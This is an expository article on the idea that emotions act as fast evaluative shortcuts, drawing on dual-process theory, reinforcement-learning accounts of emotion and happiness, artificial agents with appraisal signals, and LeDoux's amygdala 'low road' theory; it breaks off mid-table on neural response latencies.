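# Emotion as a fast evaluative shortcut in humans and artificial agents

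## The claim that emotion is a shortcut

Emotions such as fear, anger, joy and disgust are responses to events that matter to the creature that has them. Philosophers have written about them since antiquity and scientists took them up in the nineteenth century, but the two groups still share no definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) shows. There is more agreement about what emotions are good for. Many psychologists, neuroscientists and AI researchers see emotion as a fast, low-effort way to move an agent towards what is good for it and away from what threatens it, before slow reasoning finishes. In one version of this idea, emotion is the body's way of driving an organism to survive, thrive and reproduce. Lyon and Kuchling, who ask where in nature good-or-bad evaluation occurs, trace this version from the early work of the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio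 through four recent books by leading researchers in the field.

The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux (2002), in *Emotion, Memory and the Brain*, described the stock illustration, in which a walker in the woods catches sight of a slender curved shape on the path ahead. Suppose that she jumps back, heart pounding, a moment before she can see whether the shape is a snake or a stick. If it is a stick, she has wasted a little effort, but if it is a snake, the jump may have saved her life.

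### The argument in premises

Behind the example is a short argument:

1. An agent has limited time and limited computing power.
2. Some situations punish delay.
3. A stored or built-in signal of good or bad costs less to use than working out what each option would lead to.
4. So an agent that follows such signals will do better than an agent that always deliberates.

Deliberation here means choosing by working through the consequences of options step by step. The computation required grows very quickly. An agent with ten possible actions at each step that wants to look five steps ahead has 100,000 sequences to consider, and real problems are usually much larger. Huys and Renz (2017), in *A Formal Valuation Framework for Emotions and Their Control*, concluded that full valuation of this kind is impossible for any agent with realistic resources, which then needs some way to ration its thinking.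 *Decision-Making From the Animal Perspective* (2019) makes a similar point about animals, which have to trade growth against survival and reproduction in environments far more complex than most models allow for. Greater intelligence doesn't remove the problem. Gros (2021), in *Emotions as Abstract Evaluation Criteria in Biological and Artificial Intelligences*, observed that more intelligent animals have more options to choose among and also, it seems, more emotions. He took this as a sign that emotion is a general method for attaching value to options rather than a leftover from a more primitive past.

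The second premise matters more than it seems to, because a fast reaction is useful only when delay is harmful. LeDoux expects a fast reaction because missing a danger does more harm than a false alarm. Suppose a jump does 1 unit of harm and a snakebite 1,000, and a real snake has a one-in-ten chance of striking while the walker stands and looks. Looking first then does about 100 units of harm on average when the shape is a snake and none when it is a stick. Jumping at once is therefore the better policy if more than about one such shape in a hundred is a snake. If snakes are only slightly more common than that, nearly every jump will be a false alarm. If the snake is behind glass, looking first does no harm, so there is no reason to jump, however venomous the species.

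The signals in the third premise come from two sources. Rolls defines emotions as states that rewards and punishers produce. He distinguishes stimuli that are rewarding or punishing without learning, such as pain or the taste of food to a hungry animal, from stimuli that become so by association with them. Both kinds spare the agent a calculation when it chooses, because evolution or past experience has already set the stimulus's value.

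There are two gaps between these premises and the claim that emotion is a shortcut. First, the signals have to be right often enough in the agent's environment, and the argument doesn't guarantee this. A walker who learned her fears in viper country may do badly where the only curved things on paths are sticks and garden hoses. The second, wider gap is that the argument shows only that signals requiring little computation are useful. This is also true of the blink reflex and of a rule such as "step back from anything thin and curved", neither of which is an emotion. Someone who wants the conclusion to be about emotion must say what emotion adds to a reflex or a rule.

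Borotschnig (2025), in *Synthetic Emotions and Consciousness*, proposed a design for an artificial agent whose controller draws on two sources. Unmet needs produce urgency and a good-or-bad signal, and a store of past episodes supplies what he calls a "hunch", a good-or-bad leaning based on similar situations but without any recollection of them. Together they favour a broad policy such as "approach" or "flee". A later step then turns "flee" into a particular movement that suits the place. After acting, the agent evaluates the outcome and stores the episode. Unlike a reflex, which ties one stimulus to one movement, an emotion-like signal in this design biases a whole family of actions and leaves the details open. Borotschnig also uses the design to rule out programs that merely have a variable named "fear".

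### What the words mean

The encyclopedia gives an example similar to the walker's, in which a hiker encounters a grizzly bear. She evaluates the bear as dangerous, her heart rate rises, she feels something unpleasant, her eyes widen, she tends to flee and her attention fixes on the bear. Theorists disagree about which of these parts are essential. The psychologist Klaus Scherer's well-known definition, quoted in the encyclopedia, requires synchronized changes in most or all of five bodily and mental subsystems, in response to an event that the organism evaluates as relevant to its major concerns. A looser definition is enough for comparing humans with machines, in which an emotion is a coordinated change in evaluation, attention, body and readiness to act, triggered by something that matters to the agent. Theorists also disagree about whether the agent must feel the emotion.

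Appraisal is the assessment, often automatic, of what an event means for the agent's goals. Magda Arnold, who introduced the notion into psychology in 1960, thought that people appraise things as good or bad, present or absent, and easy or hard to attain or avoid. In her account, fear comes from appraising something as bad, not yet present, and hard to avoid. Appraisal explains why the same snake-like shape frightens a walker and delights a herpetologist. Valence is whether the evaluation is positive or negative, and arousal is the intensity of the state, from calm to agitated. They vary separately, so the walker's fright and the herpetologist's delight may be equally intense but opposite in valence.

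### Fast does not mean automatic or unconscious

The shortcut claim draws on an old distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, effortful thinking. Psychologists call theories built on this distinction dual-process theories, and they are best known by the labels "System 1" and "System 2". In the popular version, System 1 is fast, automatic, unconscious and prone to bias, while System 2 is slow, controlled, conscious and mostly correct. If these features always occurred together, showing that an emotional response was fast would also show that it was automatic, unconscious and prone to bias.

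Leading defenders of dual-process theory are among those who reject the idea that each type of thinking has a fixed set of features. *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) drops the "system" labels and keeps only a few defining features. Type 1 processes run autonomously and don't need working memory, the limited store that holds information while a person uses it. Type 2 processes do need working memory, and they let a person simulate hypothetical situations. In this account, speed, awareness and correctness only correlate with the two types, so it is a fallacy to assume that a fast process must be Type 1.

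A puzzle shows that the features don't always occur together. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Asked the price of the ball, nearly everyone first thinks of 10 cents, though the answer is 5. *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*, which discusses critics of the two-type scheme, points out that nobody has found a manipulation that makes people think of a different wrong number first, so in that sense the response is beyond control. But it is also intentional, because the number comes to mind only if the person means to solve the puzzle.

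In emotions, too, speed, lack of awareness and lack of control don't always occur together. The walker's jump is quick and involuntary, but she may be fully aware of the shape and of her own jump. Someone waiting for a medical result may spend a week in growing dread, which is slow and fully conscious but no easier to stop. Sherman and Klein (2023) conclude that researchers have to test which of these features a given process has. Timing a process shows how fast it is, but not whether it has the other features.

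### Three senses of "bypass"

People who say that emotion bypasses deliberation can mean at least three things, and the walker can illustrate them all.

An evaluation may act before deliberation. A walker who sees a snake-like shape is already moving while the slower analysis of the shape is under way. LeDoux proposes that the brain has two routes from the senses to the defensive response, one quick and crude and the other slower and more accurate. In his account, the slower route later either confirms that the shape is a snake or stops the response.

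An evaluation may also replace deliberation. Suppose the walker, still shaken, comes to a fork, finds that the grassy branch looks nasty and takes the other one. She never works out, then or later, how likely snakes are on either branch or how much longer the detour is. She need not be in a hurry, since she could stand at the fork for a minute and still choose based on how nasty the grassy branch looks.

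Alternatively, the evaluation may decide what deliberation works on. After jumping, the walker thinks hard about the shape, whether it has moved and how to get round it, and no longer about where to have lunch. Huys and Renz proposed that emotions limit thinking in this way, by restricting the behaviours and states that an agent considers. *Neural Bases of Affect-Based Impulsivity* gives the example of Ada, who is ashamed after an argument. She drops her plan to watch a television show and takes on the goal of getting rid of the feeling. When a walk does not help, she considers drinking, trying another way to calm herself, or going home to talk the argument through. She may weigh these options carefully, but the shame has already excluded most of the other things she could have done that evening from consideration.

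Dual-process theories cover the first two senses better than the third. In the kind that Evans and Stanovich favour, Type 1 processing supplies a default response, and Type 2 processing may or may not intervene. The evaluation acts before deliberation if Type 2 processing intervenes late, and instead of deliberation if it never intervenes. Other theorists propose that the two types of processing run in parallel and compete. Neither account has an obvious place for an evaluation that narrows the options for deliberation and then has no further influence on it.

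Each sense needs its own evidence. To show that an evaluation acts before deliberation, an experimenter has to time both and find that the response begins before the person has identified the object or compared any options. Timing doesn't help with the fork in the path, where the test is whether the walker's choice changes when the consequences change. If she has just learned that the region's only vipers live across the river, understands this, and still avoids the grassy branch, her choice probably comes from a stored evaluation. To show that emotion sets the list of options, a researcher has to distinguish the options the person never considered from those she considered and rejected.

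So a result about one sense of "shortcut" does not carry over to the others. A frightened person's muscles may tense long before she can name what she saw, while her later decisions remain as careful as anyone's. A chess player with an hour on the clock may consider only the moves that feel promising and calculate those in great depth. Her feelings narrow the options without rushing her or replacing her calculation. Writers on emotion easily switch between these senses, often arguing from the speed of a startled jump to the wisdom of gut feelings in general, for which the jump is poor evidence.

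### What an emotion does and how it feels

The argument so far does not depend on what fear feels like to the walker. LeDoux observed that fruit flies and snails learn to respond defensively to a signal that precedes a shock, and inferred that this sort of learning cannot depend on consciousness. Feelings, he wrote, are "not the primary business of the system that generates them". LeDoux (2014) argued that one set of brain mechanisms detects and responds to threats, while a different set produces the conscious experience of being afraid.

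Later, in Nautilus' *Feelings*, he keeps the word "emotion" for conscious feelings and declines to apply it to defensive behaviour in any organism, including humans. In this usage, the walker's jump is a defensive response and her emotion is the conscious fear that may come with it, so it is a mistake to say that emotion made her jump. The dispute is partly about a word, but it also raises the substantive question of whether the feeling has any effect of its own once the threat response has occurred.

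Engineers mostly leave the question of subjective experience alone. Borotschnig says he takes no position on it, and he designs his controller to use the shortcut without representing its own internal states. *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation* (2026) models emotion functionally, as a change in the priority of competing goals, and does not try to reproduce subjective experience. If such an agent flees sooner than a deliberating one and survives more often, that supports the claim about emotion's function, but it is not evidence that the agent feels fear.

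### If emotions are something else

The main theories of emotion differ on whether emotion can be a shortcut and, if so, where in the process the shortcut occurs. William James argued in 1884 that an emotion is the feeling of one's own bodily changes, so people are afraid because they tremble. If he was right, the walker's fear came after her body reacted, and the shortcut was whatever set off the reaction. Her fear came too late to cause this jump, though she might still learn something from it for her next walk.

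Other philosophers, such as Robert Solomon and Martha Nussbaum, identify emotions with judgements. To fear the shape is to judge that it is dangerous. This explains how an emotion can be justified or mistaken, but makes it harder to see how it could be a shortcut, since forming judgements is supposed to be the purpose of deliberation. The view also has trouble explaining why some people sincerely judge that flying is safe but are terrified of it, and how infants and animals can have fears when they arguably cannot assent to propositions. In *Insights and Blindspots of the Cognitivist Theory of Emotions*, Scarantino added evidence that stimuli can activate the fear system when the subject is unaware of having seen them. A defender can reply that these are quick, unconscious judgements. This reply also preserves the claim that emotion is a shortcut, but it extends "judgement" to the quick evaluations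 that the claim was meant to contrast with reasoning.

The shortcut claim fits best with the view that emotions are perceptions of value. Christine Tappolet argues that fear presents things as dangerous roughly as sight presents them as coloured, automatically and without the need for concepts. Fear can also persist against better knowledge, as when a visitor on a transparent platform over the Grand Canyon is frightened despite knowing that it will hold. Bennett Helm objects that seeing a straight pencil as bent in water is not irrational, whereas fearing what one judges to be safe seems to be, because the fear moves a person to act. This objection counts against the analogy with sight, but for the shortcut claim it mostly identifies a drawback of speed, since a signal fast enough to move a person before she has made up her mind can keep moving her afterwards.

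The last dispute is over whether "fear" names one thing. Basic emotion theorists hold that at least five emotions (happiness, sadness, fear, anger and disgust) each have a dedicated function, so each could be a separate shortcut. Van Heijst and colleagues (2023) contrast this position with its main rival, a theory developed by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett. According to that theory, the brain constructs each instance of emotion as the occasion requires, out of several ingredients, and the circuits for defence are only one of them. A constructionist can accept the whole story of the walker's jump except for calling its cause "fear". On this view, an old defensive response got her off the path so quickly, and "fear" is the category under which her brain combined that response, her pounding heart and the sight of the shape into a single experience.

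## How good and bad signals become stored values

Evolution builds in some of the stored signals of good and bad that an agent uses as shortcuts, but the agent has to learn the rest from experience. The best-developed account of how it does so comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn by trial and error which actions lead to reward. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017) surveys the many models that connect emotion to this kind of learning.

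*What are Emotional States and Their Functions?* (Rolls, 2018) defines a reward as anything an animal will work for, and a punisher as anything it will escape from or avoid. Reinforcement learning puts both on one scale, as a number *r* that is positive for rewards and negative for punishers. An animal that must choose between starving and eating something foul needs some way to compare the two. *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion* (Broekens, 2018) calls this a common currency, and adds that the brain need not keep it in a separate place.

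A value function, V, is a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from each situation. The agent improves the estimate by using the prediction error, which is the difference between the outcome it received and the outcome it expected. The standard method, temporal-difference learning, makes a small correction after every step:

error = r + γV(next) − V(now)

change in V(now) = α × error

Here r is the reward on this step, V(now) is the stored value of the situation the agent is leaving, and V(next) is the stored value of the situation it has just reached. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the learning rate α sets how far each error moves the estimate. The agent can update V(now) before it knows the final outcome because it uses V(next) to estimate the rewards still to come. V(next) is also a guess, but the agent makes it with one more step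 of information.

### Three walks past a snake

Suppose a snake always bites the walker at a spot just past a bend in a path. The bite is worth −10 and ends the walk. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 1, and let the values of the bend and the snake's spot both start at 0. The walker updates the bend first and the snake's spot second, the order in which she leaves them.

| Walk | Error at the bend | V(bend) afterwards | Error at the snake | V(snake) afterwards |
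|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| 2 | −5 | −2.5 | −5 | −7.5 |
| 3 | −5 | −5 | −2.5 | −8.75 |

On the first walk V(bend) stays at 0, because the spot she reaches next still has a value of 0. On the second walk that spot is worth −5, so stepping towards it produces a negative error and V(bend) drops to −2.5. By the end of the third walk V(bend) is −5, so the bend alone now signals danger, although nothing unpleasant has ever happened there. If she later reaches the bend from a new track whose value is still 0, arriving there produces an error of −5 before any snake is in sight.

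This example is too short to show temporal-difference learning at its best. A walker who ignored V(snake) and used each bite to update every place she had passed would have V(bend) at −8.75 after three walks, which is closer to the truth. Temporal-difference learning does better when the agent reaches a familiar situation by an unfamiliar route. If the walker takes a second path, recognises the snake's spot at the end of it, and turns back unharmed, the error for that path is −8.75, so its value falls to −4.375 without another bite. A walker who learned only from final outcomes would record that walk as harmless.

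### Why looking up a value is cheap

With a value function, an agent with ten possible actions only has to look up the values of the ten situations one step away, instead of searching 100,000 five-step sequences. It doesn't even need to predict where its actions lead if it stores a value for every action in every situation, as in SARSA, the method Broekens uses to explain his theory. At the bend, the walker would then compare a low value for "go on" with a higher one for "turn back", and turn back.

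The walker needs little calculation when she chooses because she already learned the bend's value from being bitten. But V(bend) = −5 only summarizes those experiences and doesn't record that a snake caused them. If a ranger removes the snake and tells her so, she can use the news immediately by planning, but hearing it doesn't change the stored number.

On her first walk past the empty spot, V(bend) gets worse, falling from −5 to −6.875, because she leaves the bend for a spot whose value is still −8.75 and only then discovers that it is safe. V(bend) rises above −5 again only after the third safe walk. If she avoids the bend altogether, its value stays the same however long the snake has been gone. An agent that can both plan and look up stored values must therefore also choose when to plan.

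### Which quantity is the emotion?

The learning rule contains a reward, a stored value and an error, and theorists have tied emotion to each of them.

Rolls classifies emotions by what happens to a reward or punisher. Receiving a reward produces pleasure, which becomes elation or ecstasy as the intensity rises. The prospect of a punisher produces apprehension, fear or terror. People feel relief when a punisher stops or fails to arrive, and may feel frustration, anger or sadness when a reward stops or fails to arrive. The cases where something fails to arrive depend on expectation, since people are frustrated by a missing reward only if they had reason to expect it.

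His account of emotion's purpose explains why he doesn't equate emotion with every learned response. Once an animal has learned that something is punishing, sometimes from one experience, avoiding it becomes a goal, and the animal can use any action that serves that goal. A habit, however, is as inflexible as a reflex, and after long practice it may run almost automatically with little emotion. By this account, a commuter who swerves round the same pothole every morning has learned that hitting it is bad, but she need not have an emotion about it.

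The Delft group of Broekens, Moerland and Jonker worked more directly with the equations. *A reinforcement learning model of joy, distress, hope and fear* treats a negative V as fear and a positive V as hope, because both concern future loss or gain, and treats joy and distress as something like the error. For the walker, this gives a fear of 5 at the bend after three walks, and distress of 10, then 5, then 2.5 at successive bites. In *Fear and Hope Emerge from Anticipation in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Moerland, Broekens and Jonker then argued that a stored value isn't enough for hope or fear, because the agent also has to anticipate, which requires a model of the world that it can run forward.

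By 2018 Broekens had the more ambitious theory that all emotions are manifestations of temporal-difference errors. In this theory, distress is a negative error, and fear is a negative error that arises while the agent imagines what might happen next. Broekens gives the example of his six-year-old son, who climbs on rocks without fear because he isn't looking ahead. When the boy looks into a ravine while his mother holds him, he is objectively safer, but she is afraid. She is simulating the fall, and her fear is the simulated drop in value. The theory also fits the order in which emotions develop, because infants show distress in their first months, while researchers usually first report fear at seven or eight months.

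The theory has some odd consequences, most of which Broekens accepts. An error measures change, so it disappears once learning is complete. By the tenth bite the walker's error is only about −0.02, so her distress should be negligible. Broekens can answer that the bite still hurts, because he classes pain as a sensation that contributes to reward, not as an emotion. Fear should also fade. If V(bend) and V(snake) have both settled at −10, imagining the step between them produces no error. Someone who is quite certain of being bitten should then feel no fear on the way, which is hard to believe of a real person.

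Broekens's definition also leaves out the startled jump away from a snake-like shape. He calls startle, rage and sexual drive "proto-emotions" because they are hard-wired responses that don't require the agent to evaluate a change in its situation. In his view, the anticipated drop in value makes the mother tighten her grip, and fear is how that drop manifests itself, not the cause of her action. If he is right, the shortcut is the change in value, and the emotion is better described as a sign that the shortcut is in use.

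### Happiness in a gambling game

These theories are easier to assess when the numbers can be compared with what people report feeling. Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, made this comparison for happiness. They scanned 26 people who made 150 choices between a sure amount of money and a gamble, and asked them after every two or three choices how happy they were at that moment. On average, they began with £20 and finished with £28.51, but they were no happier at the end (their ratings went from 60 to 54 on a 100-point scale, a difference well within chance).

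The equation that best explained their ratings, allowing for its complexity, was:

Happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ f^(t−j) CR(j) + w₂ Σ f^(t−j) EV(j) + w₃ Σ f^(t−j) RPE(j)

Each sum runs over all trials j up to the present one, t. CR is a sure reward that the player chose, EV is the average payoff of a gamble she chose, and RPE, the reward prediction error, is the gamble's result minus its EV. The weights w set how much each kind of event matters, and the forgetting factor f makes older events matter less. The average f was 0.61, so £1 won five trials ago had about 8% of the effect of £1 won just now.

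All three event weights were positive, and the weight on prediction errors (w₃) was larger than the weight on expectations (w₂). A finished gamble with expected value EV contributes w₂ × EV + w₃ × (result − EV), which equals w₃ × result − (w₃ − w₂) × EV. Looking forward to a good gamble raises happiness, but once the result is known, a player who expected more is less happy with the same prize.

The equation accounted for 47% of the variation in ratings on average, although Rutledge and colleagues had fitted the weights separately to each person. Further experiments gave the same pattern. In one, 22 people could always see their running total, to check whether the ratings were merely guesses about earnings. In another, 21 people saw only half of the gamble results. A phone version collected ratings from 18,420 players. Rutledge and colleagues also used the weights from the scanner study to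 predict ratings in these other experiments. This was a harder test, and the median fit was lower, though still above 23%.

Later work has mostly supported the equation. Vanhasbroeck and colleagues confirmed most of the results in a preregistered replication in 2021, according to *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, an entry in FORRT's atlas of replications. *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* (2026) adds a term for slow drift in mood and reports average fits of 64% to 69% in three groups and 47% in a clinical group.

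These findings don't show that happiness is the same thing as a prediction error. In the scanner study, activity in the ventral striatum, which receives dopamine signals related to reward, predicted later happiness ratings. But while people were considering how happy they were, activity in the right anterior insula, not the striatum, tracked the ratings. *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (Blain and Rutledge, 2020) separated two things that the original game had mixed together: how likely an option was to win and how much it would pay. Happiness followed surprises about the likelihood, which players needed to learn, but not surprises about the amount. The amount affected their choices, but surprises about it taught them nothing useful. So momentary happiness seems to track learning more closely than it tracks the values used to choose the next action.

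### Mood and the next lesson

Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues (2016), in *Mood as Representation of Momentum*, propose that happiness, as a summary of recent surprises, improves learning as well as resulting from it. Their example is an animal foraging among fruit trees in spring. Each tree holds more fruit than the animal expected, because the same sunshine is ripening all of them. If the animal updates its expectation for each tree separately, it will be slow to catch up. But repeated good surprises improve its mood, and a good mood makes each new fruit seem better than it is. If the animal expects 2 from a tree and finds 4, then with a learning rate of α = 0.5 its expectation rises to 3. If its mood makes the 4 seem like 5, the expectation rises to 3.5, which in spring will probably be more accurate.

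In this theory, mood represents momentum, the direction and speed at which rewards are changing. *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood* describes a family of models based on this idea, in which prediction errors raise or lower mood until it approximates the rate of change in available reward.

The bias does harm when the mood comes from something unrelated to what the agent is judging. In an experiment that Eldar and colleagues discuss, people played one set of slot machines, won or lost $7 on a wheel of fortune, and then played a second set with similar odds. Among those who described themselves as emotionally unstable, winners later preferred the second set and losers preferred the first. They had attributed the wheel's effect to the machines. A bad mood can also make outcomes seem worse, which produces more bad surprises and worsens the mood. Eldar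 and colleagues suggest that loops like this contribute to depression and bipolar disorder. That remains a hypothesis, and the slot-machine experiment tested only one small change of mood in a laboratory.

### What appraisal signals do for artificial agents

Engineers can test whether emotion-like signals are useful by adding them to an agent and measuring what changes. In *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Prasad (2026) gave a grid-world agent six appraisal signals at every step, as extra input to the part that learns the value function. The signals covered the relevance of the agent's situation to its goal, progress towards the goal, certainty, novelty, whether rewards matched predictions, and "coping potential", defined as the share of threats outside the agent's view.

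Adding appraisals to the agent's input did not improve performance by itself. In the two environments where Prasad compared them, agents with and without appraisals solved the task every time. Behaviour changed when the agent also received a penalty whenever coping potential was low. In one environment, a valuable goal lay behind a corridor lined with lava, and a goal worth 15% as much lay in the open at the same distance. The ordinary agent went for the valuable goal 73% of the time. As the penalty increased, this fell to zero, but the agent still completed the task by reaching the less valuable goal.

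Prasad also tried penalties of the same size and frequency with the appraisal scrambled, randomised or swapped for a different one. Avoidance of the risky route dropped from 100% to between 0 and 20%, so the penalty has to follow the actual threat to work. This answers part of the objection that the agent avoids lava simply because a programmer penalises it for going near. The signal made the agent safer but reduced its reward. Some avoidance also persisted after Prasad removed the penalty, and the anxious agents recovered only through graded exposure to what they avoided, much as the walker has to return to the bend before V(bend) can improve.

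*Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation* reports a clearer gain. Its agent has to balance energy, safety and achievement. One network has already learned how to act under any given set of priorities, and a second learns which priorities to set in each state, with long-term survival as its only reward. In the paper's example, the agent gathers energy early on and turns to achievement when it can no longer recharge. It outperformed the fixed priorities and hand-written rules that the researchers tested it against. However, the second network can only choose among behaviours that the first has already learned, and according to the paper's own analysis, such an agent can at most match an unrestricted optimal one. Flexible priorities are a convenient way to find good behaviour, but the result doesn't show that they make anything new possible.

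Some affective signals are meant to inform an observer rather than help the agent. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Grounding Insight*, average the size of the last five temporal-difference errors and call the result "Insight", which is meant to show a human teacher that a robot that keeps failing is still learning. They deliberately drop the sign of the error, since a large negative error can be as instructive as a positive one. This makes sense for a display, but without a sign the signal has no valence, so it can't show whether things are going well or badly.

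### Sutskever's proposal

The comparison between emotion and value reached a much wider audience in November 2025, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence. In the interview, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever recalled a patient who lost his emotions through brain damage and could then barely make decisions. Patel suggested that the man had lost something almost like a value function. Sutskever agreed that the machine-learning counterpart of emotion should be "some kind of a value function thing", but he didn't think there was a great analogy at present, because value functions play little part in how people now train models.

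His explanation was more about learning than about quick choices. In the simple form of training he described, a model may take thousands of steps on a problem and receive a score only at the end. A value function provides feedback earlier. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong and can learn from it without finishing the game. Likewise, a model that concludes after a thousand steps that an approach is hopeless could use that conclusion to become less likely to repeat the choice that led there.

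Sutskever then conceded that anything you can do with a value function, you can do without one, only more slowly. Learning more slowly means a larger computing bill for a company training a model, while an animal may not survive the additional snakebites. The concession is consistent with the case for emotion as a shortcut, which rests on efficiency, but it counts against the inference that an AI system must have emotions, or something like them, to be capable.

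Sutskever also moved between two claims. One is that emotion *is* a value function, so being afraid of the bend means having a low V(bend). Later in the conversation, he suggested that emotions *modulate* the human value function in a way that evolution has hard-coded. This is closer to Eldar's idea of mood, in which a feeling changes how the agent learns its values but is not itself a value. A drug that removed fear would erase V(bend) if fear were the value, but would leave it in place if fear only adjusted it.

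Sutskever also thought that emotions are fairly simple, perhaps simple enough for people to map out, and that this simplicity is why they still serve us in a world so unlike the one they evolved in. He gave hunger as a possible failure because it guides people badly where food is abundant, though he was unsure whether it counted as an emotion. Guilt is harder to reconcile with his view. As Broekens points out, to feel guilt a person has to recognise that there are others, put herself in someone else's place, see that she caused the harm and judge how bad it was. Sutskever's defenders can reply that the resulting signal is simple even when the process behind it is not. Rolls likewise allows that working out whether an event is rewarding may take very complex thought. But if the evaluation takes that much thought, it no longer obviously takes less effort than deliberation. Guilt would save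 effort mainly on later occasions, when the person can reuse the verdict.

### Fear, anger and the number in the program

A single number can represent how good or bad a situation is, but not what kind of bad it is. Fear and anger are both unpleasant, but a frightened person tends to back away while an angry one tends to advance. If both states are represented only by a V of −5, that value can't explain the difference in behavior.

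The simplest solution is to store a value for each action in each situation. Suppose a walker facing a snake has stored values of −1 for retreating and −6 for lunging at it. When she faces a thief with his hand in her bag, the values are −6 for retreating and −1 for shouting and grabbing. Her best option is worth −1 in both cases, so the situations are equally bad, but she retreats from the snake and confronts the thief. Action values explain this difference in behaviour without any further mechanism. They don't explain why she would call one state fear and the other anger, because retreating is also the best option in many situations where nobody is afraid, such as when it starts to rain.

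Another reply is that emotions also depend on information about the situation. Rolls distinguishes fear of a punisher from anger at losing an expected reward, and anger from sadness by whether the person can do anything about the loss. For Broekens, anger requires a concept of self and other, so it appears only when an infant is about four to six months old. These replies are plausible, but they are incompatible with strictly identifying emotion with value. If the difference between fear and anger depends on who did what and whether one can fight back, then value is one component of an emotion, and the others must come from appraisal. Built-in Pavlovian responses, such as withdrawing from a predicted pain, may also account for some of the difference.

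The second difficulty is that values are common in software. A chess program may rate a position at −3 and play on, and hardly anyone would call it distressed. Broekens himself, in a paper on the field's main challenges, asks why anyone should label a particular learning signal an emotion. Resemblance is not enough, since a bank balance can also be negative and fall unexpectedly. A stricter test is whether the number changes several things together, as an emotion does, such as what the agent attends to, which goals it favours and what it is ready to do. The chess program's −3 affects only its choice of move. The survival agent comes closer to meeting this test because it reorders its goals as its energy runs out.

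In *Why Learning Requires Feeling*, Berg (2026) argues that a learning signal cannot lack feeling, because valence just is prediction error relative to a goal, viewed from the inside. Learning requires the direction of an error as well as its size, and he thinks a signal that marks an outcome as bad for the goal and drives avoidance already fits the description of a negative feeling. In his view, positing a separate feeling would be like insisting that heat was something more than molecular motion after physics had explained it. Berg answers the objection that this makes thermostats conscious by arguing that a thermostat evaluates but never learns, so it feels nothing. He accepts that a simple reinforcement-learning program would have a minimal form of experience, and that the training of modern AI systems would already be producing experience on a large scale.

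Berg shows that learning requires a sign, but a minus sign in an accountant's ledger also has a direction, and the accountant may change her behaviour because of it. He needs to explain why the sign is felt in one case and not in the other, and his comparison with heat assumes the identity he has to establish. Evidence from animals also poses a problem, because depleting dopamine removes their motivation to pursue rewards but leaves their apparent enjoyment of them largely intact. Berg replies that wanting and liking are two kinds of evaluation, each with its own kind of feeling, but admits it is still an open question whether liking is an evaluation relative to a goal in his formal sense.

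The most serious problem comes from Berg's own clarification that an agent still feels bad when it receives a large penalty it fully expected, because the penalty thwarts a goal. The temporal-difference error in that case is close to zero, so his equation implies that a walker who has been bitten a hundred times should feel neutral about the next bite, while his clarification implies that she should feel awful. The clarification is surely more believable, but it makes valence depend on how well she is doing relative to her goals rather than on the error she learns from.

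## How the brain responds quickly to threat

The walker needed several bites to learn the value of the bend, but she starts to jump away from a snake-like shape in a fraction of a second, and might do so even if no snake had ever bitten her. The best-known explanation of how a sight can affect the muscles so soon is LeDoux's, which centres on the amygdala. This small group of nuclei deep in each temporal lobe receives signals from the senses and helps trigger defensive responses, such as freezing or a racing heart.

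### Two routes to the amygdala

The theory grew out of experiments on rats that heard a tone just before a shock and soon reacted defensively to the tone alone. A sound's signal travels from the ear to the thalamus, a relay station in the middle of the brain, and can reach the amygdala from there by two routes. The direct route, which LeDoux called the "low road", skips the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. The "high road" passes through the auditory cortex, which analyses the sound in more detail. According to LeDoux's book *The Emotional Brain* (1996), a sound takes about 12 milliseconds to reach a rat's amygdala by the low road and almost twice as long by the high road, a difference of about a hundredth of a second.

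The low road loses detail. *Wired to Connect* quotes a passage in which LeDoux calls it "quick and dirty" because it can give the amygdala only a crude representation of the stimulus. This hardly matters for a simple sound. A rat can learn to fear one through either route, and *Dopaminergic Modulation of Lateral Amygdala Neuronal Activity* cites recordings in which the cortical route took more trials to learn. But Pessoa and Adolphs (2010), in *Emotion processing and the amygdala*, note that rodents need the cortex when conditioning depends on more complex discriminations. A rat with only the low road could learn that a tone predicts a shock, but it would probably also cower at similar sounds that had never preceded one.

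Extending this theory to human vision required a different pathway, because nobody has documented a direct connection from the main visual relay in the thalamus to the amygdala in rodents or primates. The proposed low road for vision runs from the eye to the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps direct gaze, then to the pulvinar, the largest part of the thalamus, and on to the amygdala. By 2010 many researchers assumed that this route evaluated emotional sights quickly, automatically and without awareness. Some of the support came from people who had lost the visual cortex on both sides of the brain. According to *An auditory “low road” for threat processing in humans*, the amygdala in such patients still responds to fearful faces, mainly to the coarse features that remain when a picture is blurred.

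### Is the cortex too slow?

Pessoa and Adolphs argued that the visual low road probably doesn't exist in primates and that nobody needs it to explain fast reactions.

Their anatomical objection is that the proposed pathway from the colliculus to the amygdala is interrupted inside the pulvinar. The visual layers of the colliculus connect to the inferior pulvinar, which has no connection to the amygdala. The medial pulvinar does connect to the amygdala, but there seem to be no long-range connections within the pulvinar to join the two parts. Damage to the colliculus also has little effect on how pulvinar neurons respond, whereas damage to the primary visual cortex abolishes responses in the inferior pulvinar. This would be odd if the pulvinar carried signals that bypass the cortex. A rat's hearing is also a poor guide to a primate's vision, because the auditory system extracts properties such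 as pitch and duration before a sound reaches the cortex. The rat's low road can therefore carry highly processed information, which the supposed visual one could not.

Their other objection is about speed. The figures below, which they collected from recordings in monkeys, show how soon neurons in each region can respond after something appears.

| Region | Earliest visual responses |
|---|---|
| Superior colliculus | 40–70 ms |
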